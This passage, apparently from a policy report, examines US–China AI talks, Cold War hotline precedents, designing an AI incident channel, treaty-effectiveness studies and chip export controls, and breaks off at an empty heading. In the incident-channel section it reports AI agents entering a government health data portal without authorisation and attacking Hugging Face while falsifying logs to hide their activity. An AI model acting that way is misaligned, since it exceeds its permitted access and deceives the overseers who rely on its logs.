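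A separate series of AI summits has attracted wider support as it has moved away from safety. The first, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, produced a declaration on catastrophic risks. At Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration of 2025. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi in February 2026, but it was voluntary and dealt mainly with access to AI and its economic benefits.

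Summit declarations on military AI have lost the support of the United States and China. Delegates from about 50 countries attended the first summit on the responsible use of military AI, in The Hague in February 2023, according to Gizmodo's *First-Ever International Killer Robots Summit Was a Human Rights Flop*. They issued a voluntary call to action, which the United States and China endorsed. The United States published its own 12-point declaration at the same time, promising "appropriate levels of human judgment", and dozens of countries later joined it. China declined to endorse the text of the next summit, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

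## Talks between the United States and China

While countries debate texts in larger forums, the United States and China, whose companies lead in AI, have been talking directly. They have not agreed on any limits on the technology, but such talks can still prevent either government from misreading the other, help both handle an accident, and settle definitions that a later treaty would need. The United States and the Soviet Union used two modest arrangements for these purposes during the Cold War.

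### The Moscow–Washington hotline

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the Americans needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The Soviet ambassador in Washington recalled that his embassy sent its reports home through Western Union, whose messenger collected them on a bicycle. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which began working at the end of August.

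The link carried typed text, not speech. A cable ran from the Pentagon to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a radio circuit through Tangier served as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language and the other side translated it, so leaders had time to think and interpreters didn't have to improvise. Operators tested the line every hour.

Leaders first used the hotline between Washington and Moscow in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, American carriers launched aircraft to help it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where the planes were going, in case nearby Soviet ships mistook them for an attack. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to threaten military action if Israel did not halt its advance in Syria. Johnson responded by moving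 his fleet closer.

A government can still send false messages over a hotline. In December 1979 President Carter used the hotline to Moscow to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops. In 2013 the United States and Russia added cyber incidents to the subjects their nuclear risk reduction centres could handle. In 2016 the Obama administration used that channel to warn Russia against interfering in the American election, and Russia denied interfering. Both channels worked as designed, but neither dispute was caused by a misunderstanding between the two governments.

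### Rules for warships

In the 1960s American and Soviet ships followed each other closely, and some captains played chicken. The American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in 1967. The two navies negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement to stop this, and their governments signed it in Moscow in May 1972.

The agreement regulated how captains behaved but did not limit the size of the fleets. Ships watching the other navy had to keep far enough away to avoid a collision, though the text specified no distance. Crews were not allowed to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, or to shine searchlights at their bridges. The navies adopted a set of signals so that captains could explain their manoeuvres without a common language. They reported incidents to each other through naval attachés and met regularly to discuss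 complaints.

Dangerous encounters became less frequent. In the Middle East war of October 1973, around 150 American and Soviet ships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious collision. The navies also kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when many other contacts stopped. Neither navy wanted to lose a ship to a reckless captain, so both already had reason to do most of what the agreement required.

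The agreement could not settle disputes about where ships were allowed to go. In February 1988 Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters that the Soviet Union claimed and the United States said it could cross. The agreement also did not cover submerged submarines, which collided too.

### Calls that went unanswered

The United States and China have had hotlines since 1998, and they have often failed when relations were at their worst. After American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's call for about a week. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach anyone in authority.

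The two countries' defence ministries added their own hotline in 2008. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then President Biden's chief adviser on Asia, said the hotlines had "rung in an empty room for hours upon hours". China cancelled several sets of military talks in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The following February an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, and China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart.

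Politics was a bigger obstacle than the equipment. Chinese officers generally need political approval before they talk to a foreign military in a crisis, and refusing a call lets Beijing show its anger. Chinese officials have also objected that safety arrangements encourage American patrols near China's coast by making them less risky. The same objection applies to rules of conduct. The two militaries agreed on non-binding rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014 and 2015, but the Pentagon later counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years.

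An AI channel could fail in the same way, since an AI accident is most likely to look like an attack when the two governments are already quarrelling. They may also be trying to repair the military lines. According to *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two armed forces agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

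### The talks of 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California to hold them. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement, and they did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

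The two presidents reached a more definite agreement at their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a political commitment with no means of verification. Neither side gave up much, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine start a nuclear war. It also doesn't cover AI that interprets warnings or advises leaders, which could mislead the people making the decision. But the Lima statement is clearer than anything on military AI since, because both governments publicly reported agreeing to the same thing.

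### Beijing and Washington, 2026

President Trump met Xi three times in 2026 before December. After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). Both governments spoke of "strategic stability" between them. Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared their accounts and found that the two governments meant different things by the phrase, which she called "a mutually useful ambiguity".

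Before the second meeting, in Washington in September, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. The proposal was limited. According to AFP's report in Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Trump wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China agreed. Xi said at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

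The summit produced the dialogue and the incident channel. Each government published its own list of results, and Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reproduces the American wording.

| Subject | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | "Super intelligence", a term it says both leaders agreed to use | "AI", with no mention of an agreed term |
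| The dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What counts as an incident | Not defined | Not defined |

The different names do little harm in a dialogue, because both governments mean the same technology, but they would matter in a treaty. If the English text limited "super intelligence" and the Chinese text limited "artificial intelligence", a later American government could take the English term in its usual sense and argue that the limits covered only systems far beyond human ability.

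The missing definition is the more immediate problem. Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained what each side would have to tell the other. The channel also came with no promise to limit anything. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote afterwards that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

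### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

The third meeting took place in Shenzhen, where Xi was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. In his television interview the next day, Bessent listed the presidents' understanding on military AI among the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

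Bessent gave different versions of what the two countries had agreed. He first said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" the technology makes. He then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human. A defence system that shoots down missiles without waiting for approval would break the first rule but probably not the others. Under the third, a general could approve an offensive and then let drones choose every target.

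The Chinese account contains none of these rules. On AI, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) includes only Xi's general call for the two countries to guard against its risks and keep it under human control. The same is true of a slightly longer version, the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026).

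Xi may have gone further in private, or Bessent may have applied a general remark about human control to the armed forces. An official American account could have cleared this up, but the United States had not published one by the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Until both governments publish the same sentence, as they did after Lima, it is safer to treat the understanding as an American claim about what Xi said. It still had some diplomatic use in Geneva that week, where American delegates mentioned the presidents' discussion while resisting a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

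Trump rejected global regulation of AI in remarks to the APEC leaders, though he also told them that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that the Chinese foreign ministry said Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence, but that its account describes no specific safety mechanism.

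### What has started

There is no clear public evidence that the dialogue has met since September. Both governments promised an exchange in or by November, and on 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance it. The Chinese accounts of the summit and Bessent's interview afterwards do not mention a separate session. The presidents did discuss AI, and either government could count that conversation as the promised exchange, but it was not a meeting of the technical officials who would have to compare safety tests.

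The incident channel was not working in mid-November, and the Chinese accounts and Bessent's interview contain no announcement that it has opened. Kennedy and Khrushchev's hotline was in use about ten weeks after the agreement was signed, even though it needed a cable across the Atlantic. An AI channel could start with two telephone numbers and two encrypted mailboxes, so engineering does not explain the delay. The governments would first have to decide which officials should answer and what they may say.

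Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Most of the announced business is trade. Officials still have to settle the tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, so both sides might start there. Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI, which makes a broad declaration on the subject unlikely. The presidents could still use the meeting to name the people who will run the incident channel.

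The talks may become politically harder after Miami. Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, expects them to push for stricter chip controls from January. The United States had already tightened its chip rules three days before Shenzhen, and China threatened countermeasures.

### First step, substitute or tactic

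The two governments' official positions overlap less than their friendly summits suggest. The American government wants to exchange information about risks while keeping its lead and its freedom to act. The Chinese government asks for more, and at a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards. He risks little by calling for them while Trump refuses, and China abstained in October when 163 countries voted for talks on an autonomous weapons agreement. Nobody yet knows how much China would accept if an American president agreed to shared rules.

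Supporters see the talks as a first step. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called a conversation about how each country sees the risks "the low-hanging fruit". Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for more. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) welcomed the May summit for bringing AI into a more pragmatic dialogue.

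People who hope small agreements will lead to larger ones can take some encouragement from the Cold War. Within weeks of the hotline agreement, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The Incidents at Sea Agreement came one day before SALT I. But the smaller deals probably did not cause the larger ones. Negotiators worked on them at the same time, and leaders agreed to both because they wanted to reduce the danger and were ready to limit weapons to do it.

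A less hopeful reading is that the talks are a substitute for limits. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation difficult. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told Bloomberg after Shenzhen that summits were unlikely to bring any substantive change. Kratsios's statement also supports this reading, because it rules out the kind of agreement that a first step would lead to.

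Some people in each country suspect that the other is using the talks as a tactic. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, and expected it to tighten its export controls anyway. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argued that Beijing was courting Trump because it needed to stop the controls from escalating. Both suspicions have some support, since the United States did tighten its controls and China did keep its response mild. Even a government that uses talks to gain time can benefit from a working hotline.

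Each government's actions at home would help distinguish these readings. A state that wanted the channel only for show would have no reason to require its own companies to report accidents.

### A working incident channel

The governments would first have to define an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber-attack that shuts down a hospital. The OpenAI agent that entered an Australian government health data portal would have met Triolo's definition but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold could overwhelm officials with trivial reports, while a high one might delay the first call until someone had been hurt.

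One solution would be two levels of notification. Unauthorised access to a government, hospital or power system could require written notice within a day, and anything involving nuclear command systems could require an immediate call. Sisson said that word of a nuclear case should quickly reach both leaders. The definition would work best if it covered what had happened and not why, because the two governments usually do not yet know the reason.

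Each side also needs named contact points with staff on duty at all hours. Triolo suggested technical specialists, who could work from existing AI safety institutes or new regulators. They would need standing permission to answer. If a Chinese official had to ask the Party leadership first, calls on the AI line would go unanswered, as they have on the military lines. They would also need a way to prove who they were, since an AI system can now imitate a voice or an official's writing. The 1963 hotline protected its messages with encryption keys that each side delivered through its embassy.

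A duty to report is the hardest part, because a government can only pass on incidents that its companies have disclosed to it. According to its technical report, OpenAI concluded on 20 July 2026 that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack had ended a week earlier. VOA notes that the agents had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Triolo therefore thinks both countries would need domestic rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to do this, but they report to the state and usually have 15 days to do so.

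A simple calculation shows why the duty matters. Suppose an attack by American AI agents disables a Chinese hospital network, and Beijing thinks there is a 40% chance that it was deliberate. Suppose also that Washington would report 90% of its accidents, and would falsely claim an accident in 30% of deliberate attacks. If Washington calls, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls to

(0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 18%.

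If it stays silent, the chance rises to about 82%.

| Share of accidents Washington reports | Chance of a deliberate attack after a call | Chance after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 82% |
| 50% | 29% | 48% |
| 30% | 40% | 40% |

If Washington were as likely to call after an attack as after an accident, Beijing could not use the call to work out which had happened. When governments report accidents reliably, a call is more reassuring, but silence is also more alarming, which is dangerous if the silent government is innocent and the company involved has not noticed the problem. Officials on each side should therefore be able to ask the other about an incident, and to reply within an hour or so that they do not know yet and are looking into it.

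A caller could be more convincing by supplying facts that the victim can check and a liar would avoid giving, such as when the developer will shut the agents down. More detailed evidence involves a transparency–security trade-off, because logs that prove an incident was accidental may also reveal how a model works, and a victim that explains the damage exposes its own weak points. Triolo said the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. The two sides could agree on a short standard form listing the affected network, the time, the addresses the agents used and the steps taken to stop them.

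Finally, the channel would need regular tests. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to make a habit of talking before an emergency. A daily test message would check the equipment, and a few unannounced drills a year would show whether anyone with authority answers at night. The governments could also agree in advance not to suspend the channel during a dispute over Taiwan or chips. Beijing could break that promise at once, but a missed test would give Washington some warning before it needed to call.

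## What studies find about the effects of treaties

Histories of arms control concentrate on famous treaties, which may not be typical. To find out what treaties usually do, researchers compare many states that joined a treaty with states that did not. But governments choose which treaties to join, and they prefer the ones they already intend to keep. Researchers also cannot observe what members would have done without the treaty, so they have to estimate it.

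*Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* (Herzog 2025) sorts the explanations for joining into five groups: national security, pressure from other states, global norms, benefits tied to membership, and domestic politics. Several of these would influence a state's weapons policy even without a treaty. For example, a state with peaceful neighbours gives up little by joining, and also has little use for nuclear weapons.

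### Who joins

In a hypothetical group of 100 states, 70 have no interest in nuclear weapons and 30 would like them. Without a treaty, half of the 30 would start a weapons programme. If a treaty banned such programmes, all 70 uninterested states would join, and so would 10 of the interested ones, but five of those 10 would start programmes anyway.

This treaty has changed nothing, yet only 5 of its 80 members (about 6%) have programmes, compared with 10 of the 20 non-members (50%). A researcher who assumed that members would have behaved like non-members without the treaty would expect 40 members to have programmes, and would wrongly credit the treaty with preventing 35.

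| What the treaty does | Programmes among 80 members | Programmes among 20 outsiders | Programmes it seems to prevent | Programmes it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 10 | 35 | 0 |
| Stops four of the five cheats | 1 | 10 | 39 | 4 |

The researcher could measure the treaty's effect correctly by comparing only the states interested in nuclear weapons. If the treaty has no effect, half of these states have weapons programmes, whether or not they joined. If it stops four of the five members that would otherwise cheat, 10% of interested members have programmes, compared with 50% of interested outsiders. This comparison is hard to make because governments that want nuclear weapons seldom admit it.

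*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the American think tank CSIS, describes three types of state that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The first type never wanted nuclear weapons. The second type did, but joined under pressure from allies or to get civilian technology, and inspections then held it back. The third type has new leaders who regret their predecessors' decision to join but fear that leaving would reveal their plans. The treaty restrains only the second and third types, and both have good reason to pretend they never wanted nuclear weapons.

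Political scientists have also disagreed about whether a treaty on money changes what states do. In 2000, Beth Simmons found that states that had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain foreign payments mostly complied with it. In 2005, Jana von Stein argued that much of this apparent effect arose because the states that accepted the rule were already more likely to comply. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared more closely matched states and still found an effect.

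Selection can also make a treaty look less effective than it is. If the governments with the worst records sign to win approval, members will seem to behave badly even if the treaty does some good.

### Easy promises

Most governments keep most of their treaties. In the 1990s some scholars, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, concluded that penalties have little to do with this. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, call these scholars the managerial school.

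On the managerial view, a state that fails to comply with a treaty usually does not do so deliberately. The text may be vague, the government may lack money or skill, or its economy may have changed for reasons beyond its control. Other members should therefore help it, settle disputes about what the text means and make every member's conduct easier to see. Punishment is expensive, may start a cycle of retaliation, and can alienate a state whose support the others will need later. The late destruction of the American chemical weapons stockpile fits this view well, because the work was difficult and other members let it continue under inspection.

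Downs and his co-authors accept that compliance is generally good but explain it differently. Governments choose which treaties to attempt, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect states to keep breaking. Downs and his co-authors compare this to a school board member who cuts orchestra rehearsals and decides they are useless because her orchestras make no more mistakes at concerts than those in a district that made no cuts. She has not considered that her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

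George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argue that what matters is a treaty's depth of cooperation, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. States gain so little from cheating on a shallow treaty that they comply even if nobody would punish them. SALT I, which froze missile launchers at roughly their existing numbers, was fairly shallow.

Downs and his co-authors illustrate the link between depth and punishment with two countries that charge each other tariffs of 100% and agree to equal cuts. If one cheats, the other abandons the agreement for a set number of periods. Each country values a benefit in the next period at 95% of the same benefit now. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5% cut. As the cuts deepen, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. Even a threat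 never to cooperate again cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, found a correlation of 0.74 between the depth of environmental agreements and the strength of their enforcement, where 1 would be a perfect match. This shows that governments tend to add penalties when they ask more of each other, but it doesn't show that the penalties work. Still, it would be odd for governments to keep adding penalties to demanding agreements if the penalties were irrelevant.

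The managerial view is more accurate for agreements that no state gains by breaking, such as Downs's example of procedures for notifying other states of a nuclear accident. An AI incident channel is similar, though a government could gain by hiding an embarrassing incident. For limits on weapons, Downs defines enforcement as anything that makes the harm to a state from cheating greater than the benefit, including steps that no treaty mentions. By this definition, the United States enforced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty when it refused to conclude the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) until the Soviet Union dismantled its radar.

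### Two hundred and twenty-four evaluations

The broadest statistical review is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). Over ten years, the team searched 11 databases and screened 24,096 records, according to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, a campaign group. They found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. Hoffman's co-author Mathieu Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?* that only about 82 of these, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies.

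The reviewed treaties covered the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters, security, and trade and finance, but only those on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Two of the largest social benefits in the review came from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which reduced child labour and eased migration to new member countries. By contrast, studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour and worse human rights practices. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them. If so, the link may reflect which governments signed rather than any harm done by the convention.

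Hoffman's team tested four design features of treaties outside trade and finance. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results. The other three were procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency. These are close to the tools the managerial school recommends, so the result favours Downs and his co-authors.

The evidence that enforcement helps is limited, though. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did two of the five environmental ones. None of the other 28 did. The finding that enforcement could help outside trade and finance therefore seems to depend on two environmental treaties. The other 28 include human rights, humanitarian and maritime treaties as well as security ones, so the review contains few security treaties and none with formal enforcement.

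Hoffman's team also considered only treaties among more than two countries. This excludes the agreements most like a deal between the United States and China, such as SALT I, the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START. In treaties between two rivals, the main penalty for a violation is that the other side stops complying too. Downs would count that as enforcement, but it would not appear on a list of formal sanctions.

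Another limitation is that the review can show how consistently treaties had effects in the intended direction, but not how large those effects were. To compare studies of child labour with studies of pollution, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty (the standard error). An effect of 1 with a standard error of 0.5 therefore gives the same Z-statistic, 2, as an effect of 10 with a standard error of 5.

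Environmental treaties can have a weak average effect even though one of them, the Montreal Protocol, succeeded. Poirier and Hoffman write that many treaties may lack rigorous studies. "Intended effects" are hard to define in arms control. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage as aims, and finds that the Nixon administration pursued several at once in the ABM Treaty. A treaty could make war less likely without shrinking arsenals.

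Treaties from economic bodies such as the World Trade Organization had measurable effects, while those from UN agencies did not. Effects also tended to shrink as the number of negotiating states grew. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that consensus bargaining weakens treaty texts. The history of the autonomous weapons talks supports this, but large forums also tend to take on different subjects from small ones, which may explain some of the difference.

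Effects were also larger at signing than at ratification or entry into force. The researchers read this as a sign that negotiating and signing change governments' attitudes, and that this matters more than the later legal steps. The selection problem could also explain the pattern, since a government may sign after it has already decided to change its policy, and the change would then appear in the data at the time of signing.

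### Did the NPT stop bombs?

Nuclear weapons are the best-studied case in arms control, but researchers still disagree about whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) limits their spread. CSIS cites a tally of 13 statistical studies, of which six found less proliferation among NPT members and seven found mixed results or no significant link. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* gives as one reason for optimism that no state has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. However, states that never wanted a bomb account for much of that record.

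The tally comes from *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), in which Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for selection. For each country-year (one country in one year), they estimated how likely the country was to have ratified the NPT, given what else they knew about it. They then paired country-years that looked very similar, except that only one of the two countries had joined.

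After matching comparable country-years inside and outside the treaty, the study estimated a 6.65% chance that a non-member would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year and a 1.14% chance that a member would, a reduction of about 83%. It also found that membership had a significant effect on whether states acquired nuclear weapons.

CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that it settles the matter. Matching corrects only for differences researchers can observe, and states hide their interest in nuclear weapons. In the example of 100 states, suppose ten uninterested members have nuclear reactors and hostile neighbours, so a researcher mistakes them for interested ones. The researcher would then find 5 programmes among 20 seemingly interested members (25%) and 10 among 20 outsiders (50%), so the treaty would appear to halve the risk even though it had no effect.

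Fuhrmann and Lupu found that such a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their result. That makes some restraining effect likely, though its size is less certain. The data have other weaknesses. Few states have ever built nuclear weapons, and historians disagree about when secret programmes began and ended, so reclassifying a few cases can change the findings. Nearly every state has now joined the treaty, which leaves few non-members for comparison.

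CSIS raises the possibility that the question of how much treaties change is "fundamentally unidentified", an economists' term for a question that the available data cannot answer. It suggests adding detailed histories of individual countries, which can reveal what leaders wanted and feared, though secrecy limits these too. Vaynman's statistics on two centuries of arms control help to explain when rivals sign agreements, but not how much the agreements change.

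### Does the record carry over to AI?

Fuhrmann and Lupu's result is most relevant to countries that might join an AI agreement after the United States and China. The NPT places its precise duties on states without nuclear weapons, so its record is weak evidence of whether the leading powers would obey limits on themselves. The agreements that limited leading powers were too few for useful statistics.

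Biden and Xi's 2024 affirmation of human control over nuclear launches was shallow in Downs's sense, because neither government wanted anything else. A cap on training compute below the level used for today's best models would be very deep, since developers would otherwise spend heavily to exceed it. Good compliance with shallow agreements would therefore be weak evidence that the same governments would keep a deep one.

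Trade treaties are the only kind with a good record in statistical studies. An agreement that exchanged AI chips for limits on AI would partly resemble one, because each side would lose something it valued if the exchange stopped. But countries rarely fear that the goods they sell in ordinary trade will let the buyer overtake them militarily.

Most lessons for AI come from nuclear history rather than from statistics, and scholars disagree about how useful those lessons are. According to the works Hatz reviews, both technologies grew out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and could cause global harm. Kaushik and, separately, Klyman and Piliero object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of weapon, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy. Stewart adds that AI is digital and hard to detect, and Sepasspour adds that its development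 is fast and uncertain. Companies also lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from early on.

Governments disagree about how dangerous AI is. Several works contrast this with 1945, when the destruction of Hiroshima gave everyone the same evidence of the danger of nuclear weapons. This may be the difference that most weakens the case for copying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because a state that doubts the danger has little reason to accept inspections.

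People disagree most sharply about whether to create an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for AI. Critics note that the agency has struggled to enforce its own rules and that software changes much faster than an international body can. Mauricio Baker replied in 2023 that checking compliance with AI treaties could become about as manageable as it is for nuclear arms control if governments concentrated on chips and prepared the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues, who also favour controlling chips, concede that the comparison with uranium has limits, because chips give off no radiation to help inspectors find them and releasing a model's weights has no direct nuclear equivalent.

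Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ. Nuclear history offers concepts for thinking about rivalry, warnings about what fails, and precedents for ambitious proposals. Ord, for instance, studied how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bomb. He concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they build a very powerful system, because secrets would leak even under wartime security and rivals would be close behind. That warning depends on how people keep secrets, which has probably changed less than the technology.

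This is a good reason to read nuclear history, but a weaker reason to copy nuclear institutions, and no reason to expect an AI treaty to cut violations by 83%. Zaidi and Dafoe studied the attempts to bring nuclear weapons under international control in the 1940s, and they caution that they had only one case to learn from. They also found that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously discussed schemes that would normally have seemed naive, because the bomb had shocked them. An AI disaster might create a similar opening, but the Baruch Plan's failure shows that shock alone does not produce a treaty.

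## Export controls, deterrence and restraint without a treaty

A government deciding whether to negotiate a treaty has to compare the treaty with what it could do without its rival's consent. The United States can refuse to sell chips to China. It could also threaten to sabotage a Chinese project it feared, or slow its own AI development in the hope that China would feel less need to race. China has similar options.

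### From CoCom to Wassenaar

The United States and its allies founded CoCom (the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls) in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. No treaty created it. Officials met in Paris to agree on lists of restricted goods, and exceptions for important items generally needed every member's approval.

The Soviet Union evaded CoCom's controls by stealing technology and finding willing sellers. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied milling equipment that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Even so, Soviet computers stayed years behind Western ones. Central planning was partly responsible, so it is hard to say how much of the gap CoCom caused.

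CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. Its 42 members agree on lists of sensitive goods by consensus, but each decides for itself what to license, and none can veto another's sale. Russia is a member and China is not, so the arrangement is a poor tool for keeping technology from either. When the United States wanted to restrict China's supply of chipmaking machines, it therefore negotiated directly with Japan and the Netherlands.

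### American chip controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It tightened the rules a year later to stop Chinese AI companies ordering chips through overseas affiliates, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. In December 2024 the Commerce Department expanded its controls on chipmaking equipment and added controls on high-bandwidth memory, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

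President Trump then loosened the policy, announcing in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. The rule that followed (Federal Register, 2026) limits shipments of a chip to China to half of what American customers receive and requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment. Chips made abroad would presumably incur a 25% tariff when they entered the United States for testing, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

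Chinese developers had meanwhile found that they could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. The 2023 rule barred exports to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China but did not expressly cover renting computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

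The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, is meant to close this gap. Companies need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the requirement can also apply to chips already installed abroad, and linked data centres count together towards the threshold. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, but American companies that report on their chips are exempt.

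The threshold equals the full computing power of about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% efficiency, that many chips would take more than a year to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A Chinese company could perhaps rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centres, but it would struggle to use them for one large training run.

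The rule may be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had previously advised that its regulations did not cover computing as a service, and had supported a bill that would give it the power to regulate it. The bureau now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals.

### What the controls have done

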